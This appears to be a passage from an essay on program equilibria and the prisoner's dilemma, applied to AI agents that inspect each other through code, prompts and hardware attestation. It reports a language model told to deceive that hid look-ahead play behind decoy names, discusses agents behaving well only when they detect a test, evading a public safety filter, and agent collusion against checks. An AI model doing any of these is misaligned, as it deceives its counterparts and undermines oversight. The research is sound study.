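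This is a concession that a visible, binding program is an extra move and that the cooperative equilibrium belongs to another game. Barasz and colleagues are less definite about the last step of the objection, that such an equilibrium is no evidence against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet" for practical reasons. Programs would have to exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the computations might be impossibly long. If the objection is right, removing these obstacles would let more people play the program game but would not change the prisoner's dilemma itself.

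The objection doesn't affect most of this work. Ada can use the theorems about proof-seekers and simulators to decide which program to submit. These theorems all rely on the standard idea of a Nash equilibrium, and none implies that defecting in the original table is a mistake, so Binmore could accept every one. The objection applies only to someone who takes the theorems as advice to a prisoner in a separate cell.

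Critch and colleagues offer an argument that the two kinds of game are more alike than they seem, because the ordinary analysis already relies on some transparency. Players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single round only if each learns what the other will do, perhaps by talking or from a mediator. Whatever lets them learn this, they argue, could often let them show each other their commitments instead.

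This is persuasive for a stag hunt and for Chicken, where Ada's best act depends on Ben's. It fits the prisoner's dilemma worst. Ada does better by defecting whatever Ben does, so she can choose her equilibrium move without knowing anything about him.

### The designer and the program

Gauthier's Ada had to choose a disposition and later decide whether to act on it. In the program game she makes only the first choice, and her program then acts for her. This removes the need for the bridge principle, which was meant to show that if her first choice was rational, the second was too. But the game also has no place for the person Gauthier most wanted to describe, someone who is free to defect against a trusting partner and has good reason not to. A proof-seeker cooperates because of how it works, which explains its cooperation without justifying it. MacIntosh made the same point about people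 whose dispositions are mechanisms.

Critch nevertheless thinks that the running program poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two proof-seekers run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer affects the other. A causal theorist might therefore think that Ada's program would do better to print "defect", which would get her 3. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible, because Ben's proof-seeker cooperates only with programs that cooperate.

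Critch is right that no program Ada could submit would get her 3. But if a fault in her computer changed her program's printed answer to "defect" after both programs had finished, Ben's would still print "cooperate", and she would get her 3. The outcome is impossible only if the computer runs the code as written, so his argument depends on the rule that makes the code a commitment. A causal theorist can also explain why Ada should submit a proof-seeker. Ben's program reads her code before it answers, so her choice of code affects its answer.

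Programs and their designers are easy to confuse because both can be called players. In a 1987 passage quoted by Barasz and colleagues, Binmore wrote about machines that exchange Gödel numbers, using the machines as models of the players themselves. In Tennenholtz's game, the players write the machines. Binmore helped to invent the setting, yet Barasz and colleagues note that his analysis rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. That analysis treats the machine as the player, so Binmore could hold that a rational machine defects and still advise its owner to submit a different kind of machine.

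The difference matters in practice if Ada submits a program that does its own deliberating. Suppose it treats the other program's answer as fixed, compares the payoffs and picks the better act. It will defect, as causal decision theory recommends. Ben's proof-seeker finds no proof that Ada's program will cooperate, so it defects too. Ada gets 1, but would have got 2 with a program that reasoned less well by that theory's standards.

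## When AI agents that inspect one another are in a changed game

A program game needs a computer that both players trust to show each program the other's code and then run that same code. AI agents that meet on the internet usually have no such computer. A typical AI agent is a language model (a system trained to produce text) that someone has connected to tools such as email or payment systems to act for them. Suppose Ada and Ben each send an agent to settle a one-shot deal with the payoffs in the original table, and each agent can inspect the other before it acts.

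A prisoner in a separate cell can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing what the other prisoner does. If Ada can still do this, inspection has not taken her out of the dilemma in any way that matters. Inspection takes her out only if Ben's agent sees what will actually run, and if her switch would change what it sees.

### A readable script and a readable prompt

Ada's agent could be a script of a few lines, like the program that cooperates only with its own copy. Ben's agent can read the script and work out what Ada's agent will do. If Ada's agent is a language model, Ben's agent may instead see its system prompt, the standing instructions she wrote for it. The prompt might read "Cooperate with any agent that will cooperate with you." But how the model acts on those words depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and nobody can work out what it will do by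 reading them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls such a policy an opaque black box, because other players observe only its actions. The paper contrasts it with submitted code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify.

Even a genuine prompt can mislead Ben, because Ada may be running it on a different model than he expects, or the model may not follow it. Proving which model is running solves only the first problem.

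Scripts can also be hard to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysing this code worked so poorly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Proving what is running

Companies already have a financial motive to swap models. Customers ask for a model by name, often through a reseller, and a smaller or compressed model costs less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues' study of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. The outputs of 11 services were statistically incompatible with the weights the models' developer had published.

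One way to catch a swap is to ask questions whose answers differ between models. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses requests such as "Name a color" and "Name a fruit", because a model that gives an unusual answer tends to give it again. Of 96 services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. Of the other four, one had substituted a different model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. *DiFR* (2025) replays a sample of a service's outputs on a trusted copy of the same model and compares the results, which requires a model whose weights are public.

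These checks suit a customer who buys thousands of answers, since a cheaper model will leave traces in many of them. They suit Ben less well, because Ada could send the identifying questions to the advertised model and the deal itself to another. Replaying the decisive output would reveal the switch, but only after Ben's agent had acted, too late for Ben to change his move.

Ben needs proof before his agent acts, and special hardware can supply some of it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the code loaded there, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does, and signs a report containing it. Ben's agent can check the signature and compare the hash with the one it expects. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the report can also include a fresh random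 number and the key for the current connection, so that Ada cannot reuse a report from another session.

The same paper warns that such a report proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. If Ada keeps her code secret, Ben learns little from the fingerprint. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point and finds a different gap in zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that code has some property without revealing the code. A proof about a fixed piece of code doesn't show that the agent Ben is dealing with runs that code. The survey describes a combination that might help, in which a language model inside the sealed region reads the secret code and issues a verdict tied to the code's fingerprint, though Ben would then have to trust the model's judgement.

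*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps most of an agent private. A public program runs in the sealed region and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through a safety filter. The developer's agent runs inside this program but stays secret. Each signed report covers the public program and the particular response. The check failed in all 10 trials in which the researchers changed a line of the filter, all 100 in which they altered a byte of the report, and all 100 in which they altered the response.

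The proof took about a tenth of a second to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. Running in the sealed region slowed the filters and responses by 25 to 38%, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about a cent. The language model ran elsewhere, so anyone checking the report still had to trust the company that supplied the model, as well as Amazon, whose hardware signed the report. These companies are part of the answer to Binmore's question about what enforces a commitment.

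Jin and colleagues stress that their proof does not establish safety. One of their two filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer could study the public code to find ways around it. But Ada could use the same arrangement for a simpler job. Her private language model could handle the conversation, while a short public script made the final choice and cooperated only if Ben's report showed the same script. Ben would not have to understand her model, but he would have to be sure that it could not tamper with the script, a risk the researchers discuss, and that Ada had to carry out the script's choice.

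An agent can also pass a job to another agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions and refuses to run it if anything differs. The tests used only a software simulation, without signed hardware reports, and the system does not repeat the check on agents that receive the request later. If Ada's approved agent can hand the final decision to an unchecked one, Ben may not have inspected the agent that makes it.

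### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to players who see only part of each other's code. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, the transparency map, maps each program to the belief its opponent receives about it. Under full transparency, that belief assigns probability 1 to the actual program. With no transparency, the belief is the same for every program.

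A player has undetectable deviations if she can always change her act without changing the information the other player's program receives. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any act, there must be another program that performs that act on receiving that belief and looks the same to her opponent as the first.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the program game's pure equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the base game. An equilibrium is pure if neither player randomizes. For the prisoner's dilemma, the proof runs as follows:

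1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which Ada's and Ben's programs both cooperate, so that each player gets 2.
2. Since Ada has undetectable deviations, she could submit another program that looks the same to Ben's but defects on receiving the belief that her program receives about his.
3. Ben's program gets the same input as before, so it still cooperates. Ada now gets 3.
4. She gains by switching, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all.

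If Ada's program cooperates while Ben's defects, the same kind of switch raises her payoff from 0 to 1. That leaves mutual defection, which is an equilibrium here, as it is under full transparency.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if even one player can deviate undetectably, both programs defect in every pure equilibrium. Suppose Ada is that player. Her program defects in every pure equilibrium, so Ben would get 0 if his program cooperated. He can always secure at least 1 by submitting a program that defects unconditionally, so his program defects too. Ben gains nothing from being perfectly transparent himself if he cannot tell what Ada's agent will do.

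The theorem makes part of the different-game objection more precise. Ada and Ben still choose programs, which prisoners cannot do, but this extra choice doesn't change which outcomes are possible. They can cooperate because Ada's act is linked to the input to Ben's program.

Suppose Ben can see only the system prompt of Ada's agent. Ada can keep the same prompt but run it on a model that defects. If she can do this for every prompt, she has undetectable deviations, and no prompt can support mutual cooperation in a pure equilibrium. Proof of which model is running would stop her from defecting undetected, unless she could also give the model private instructions after the inspection.

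Cooperation can survive some hidden changes. In Wärneryd's second example, a player could secretly swap one rule in the first class for the other, but cooperation remained an equilibrium because neither rule would exploit another member of that class.

Detection also doesn't have to be certain. If Ben's agent defects whenever it notices a swapped model, Ada gains nothing by swapping once the chance of noticing in time reaches one half, the same threshold as for Halpern and Pass's players. If Ben can check only one deal in a hundred, Ada averages 2.98 by swapping, compared with 2 for leaving the model alone.

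### Simulations of partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations to test how much transparency cooperation needs. They used payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection, compared with 1 more in the original table. Players chose among eight programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and four chose their move by simulating how the opponent would treat other programs. The last two were the proof-seeker and a variant that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

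When those last two meet, the proof-seeker defects and its mirror image cooperates. The researchers proved this by noticing that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite acts. Since the proof-seeker never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

The researchers started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs under full transparency. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. The proof-seeker survived in every population, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that treats its opponent as the opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator.

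For partial transparency, the researchers adapted each program to act on a belief. It cooperated if the belief gave enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They varied how much probability was enough, and they varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Transparency here is the share of the initial uncertainty about which program the opponent is that the signal removes. Some signals made programs hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and others did so if their code was alike. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

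| Probability a program required | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, every population ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where populations cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. The change was abrupt. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and signals reflected behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

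Defection occurs below these levels even when deviations are detectable. At any transparency above zero, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs, so in principle each program's input reveals exactly which opponent it faces. But the programs respond only to whether a total probability passes a threshold, and many differences between beliefs don't change that. Supporting cooperation therefore requires both that a deviation be detectable and that Ben's program respond to it.

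The levels in the table don't show how transparent real agents must be. With only eight programs to choose from, a player has few ways to imitate a cooperator, whereas Ada could write as many lookalikes as she wanted. Two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the researchers assumed one answer. Under the other, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it also appears and disappears at lower levels when programs require a high probability. The researchers acknowledge a large gap between these toy programs and language models.

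### Testing an agent instead of reading it

If Ben cannot interpret the weights of Ada's model, he can test her agent by giving it a hundred practice deals and counting how often it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues treat such testing as a form of partial transparency, in which Ben sees only what the agent does on the test inputs. An agent that cooperates in every practice deal and defects in the real one has the same test record as an honest agent. Testing can therefore deter defection only if the agent cannot distinguish the real deal from a test.

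Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, and Duclaux and colleagues name this evaluation awareness as the practical concern here. It would matter less if a model were just as suspicious in real use, because it could not then use its suspicion to distinguish the two situations. Ben could also make his tests more realistic, or make the actual deal look like a test. He needs the tests and the deal to look alike to Ada's agent, and a long record of good behaviour does not establish that they do.

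### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided the problem of unreadable weights by having each language model write a program to play for it. The model takes Ada's place as the designer, and only its program is open to inspection.

They first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models have overtaken all those in the study.

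An error rate of 12% might be low enough to support conditional cooperation. Suppose constrained maximizers misjudge people of either kind 12% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With the payoffs in the original table, they do better than straightforward maximizers once they make up about 16% of the population. But the test was easier than the task Ada's agent would face. The agent has to work out how another program will treat Ada's own program, and the other program's author may have written it to mislead, whereas the strategies in the library were not written for that purpose.

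The main experiment used Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Two copies each wrote a program, the programs played a match, and the copies wrote new programs, for ten matches in all. Before each rewrite, a model received the history of play and its opponent's previous program. During the match, each program received the other's current code. The matches were either ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or a game of collecting coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains one point, and the opponent loses two. The researchers told some models only to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

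The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to the other player's past moves rather than its code. The models told to deceive attempted more exploitation but did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive models were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, models told only to maximize their score displaced the others.

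One deceptive model in the coin game planned to look a move ahead while appearing to follow a simple greedy rule. Its written plan included a decoy function and harmless-sounding names. The program it submitted used some of those names but not the decoy, so a careful reader could have found the look-ahead. Still, the model was choosing what its opponent would see as well as what its program would do. Sayre-McCord's doubt about people's signals therefore applies to readable code too, unless the reader can work out what the code does regardless of the names in it.

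These models played a repeated program game, not a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or even a one-shot program game. Each program could respond to earlier rounds, and each model could respond to earlier matches. Players who reasoned perfectly and knew which round was last might still defect throughout, just as Binmore's buyer and seller would refuse to trade, but tit for tat often does well among players who reason less exactly. The programs could read each other's code in every match, so the results don't show how much of the cooperation came from reading it.

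A smaller experiment came closer to the original idea. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, independently wrote programs after being told to cooperate with similar code. The programs then played twenty rounds without being rewritten. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This shows that two programs can cooperate without being exact copies. It is not evidence that the models would have chosen such a rule themselves, and the twenty rounds again gave the programs a history to respond to.

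### Strategies in plain language

Glass used nine short strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each round, the dictator either splits a sum of 60 equally with the recipient or takes it all, and the recipient has no move. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. It did this for all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient, including each strategy paired with itself.

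A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, since only one player acts. But each strategy meets every other in both roles. Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player has, so taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. Adding up the two roles gives these totals, with Ada's first:

| | Ben shares | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
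| **Ada takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes a relatively small sacrifice. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. In the original table, cooperating gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up.

In a disposition game built on this dilemma, the highest-scoring strategy was Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with it. Mirror scored a total of 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. None of the nine strategies was strictly dominated, but six were weakly dominated, including both unconditional ones. Mutual taking is an equilibrium in this game too, because if everyone always takes, nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

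Glass explains that conditional sharing works because the judge computes each decision from the written strategy, which leaves no later moment when a player could take the money unobserved. A strategy that would take where Mirror shares is a different document, so the deviation is detectable and other conditional strategies may respond to it differently. Glass concludes that the game rewards functional decision theory rather than causal decision theory. But a causal theorist can recommend Mirror for the same reason as a proof-seeker. Causal reasoning favours taking only when a player can still choose after the others have responded, which no player in this game can do.

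The judge had to interpret the strategies as well as enforce them. When Mirror meets itself, its text is consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. The judge chose sharing. In a closely related case, it described such a strategy as cooperative in nature and compared it to tit for tat. The language model thus supplied the expectation of cooperation that Gauthier had to assume. A judge less inclined to expect cooperation could have applied the same text and had both players take.

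Different judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Opus 4.6's decision in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 matched it in 78. The disagreements were over difficult classifications, such as whether a strategy counted as helping exploiters. This agreement is encouraging for strategies written to be understood, but it is weaker evidence about documents written to mislead a reader.

Two conditional cooperators could also punish each other. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition takes from unconditional sharers because they help exploiters survive. Another, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. The coalition takes from Chivalry because Chivalry shares with unconditional sharers, and Chivalry takes from the coalition because the coalition exploits them. Seeing each other's rules did not prevent this. Ada and Ben would need rules that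 are compatible as well as visible.

Glass limits the results to strategies that are "legible with certainty". The game guarantees that the judge applies the published text, but an AI agent's system prompt comes with no such guarantee.

### What designers should build and reveal

Designers of AI agents can apply these results. If Ben's agent can check Ada's code and respond to it, Ada benefits from giving her agent a conditional rule that his can understand and that she cannot change unnoticed. Disclosure helps her less if her agent always cooperates, because Ben's may then exploit it, and it doesn't help at all if Ben's agent ignores it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference when its owner could get a better deal. Conditional cooperation lets an agent protect its owner's interests and still gain from working with a trustworthy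 partner.

Designers may not want such cooperation when agents are meant to check each other, so Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their simulations as a model of collusion.

Suppose Ada's agent faces a single deal with the original payoffs, Ben's agent can see nothing about her agent, and neither will hear of the other again. None of these experiments shows that her agent is mistaken to defect. If both agents run the same model with the same prompt, evidential and functional decision theorists may still tell it to cooperate, as they would tell a prisoner whose replica is in the next cell. But that advice depends on the agents' similarity, and it would be the same if neither could inspect the other.
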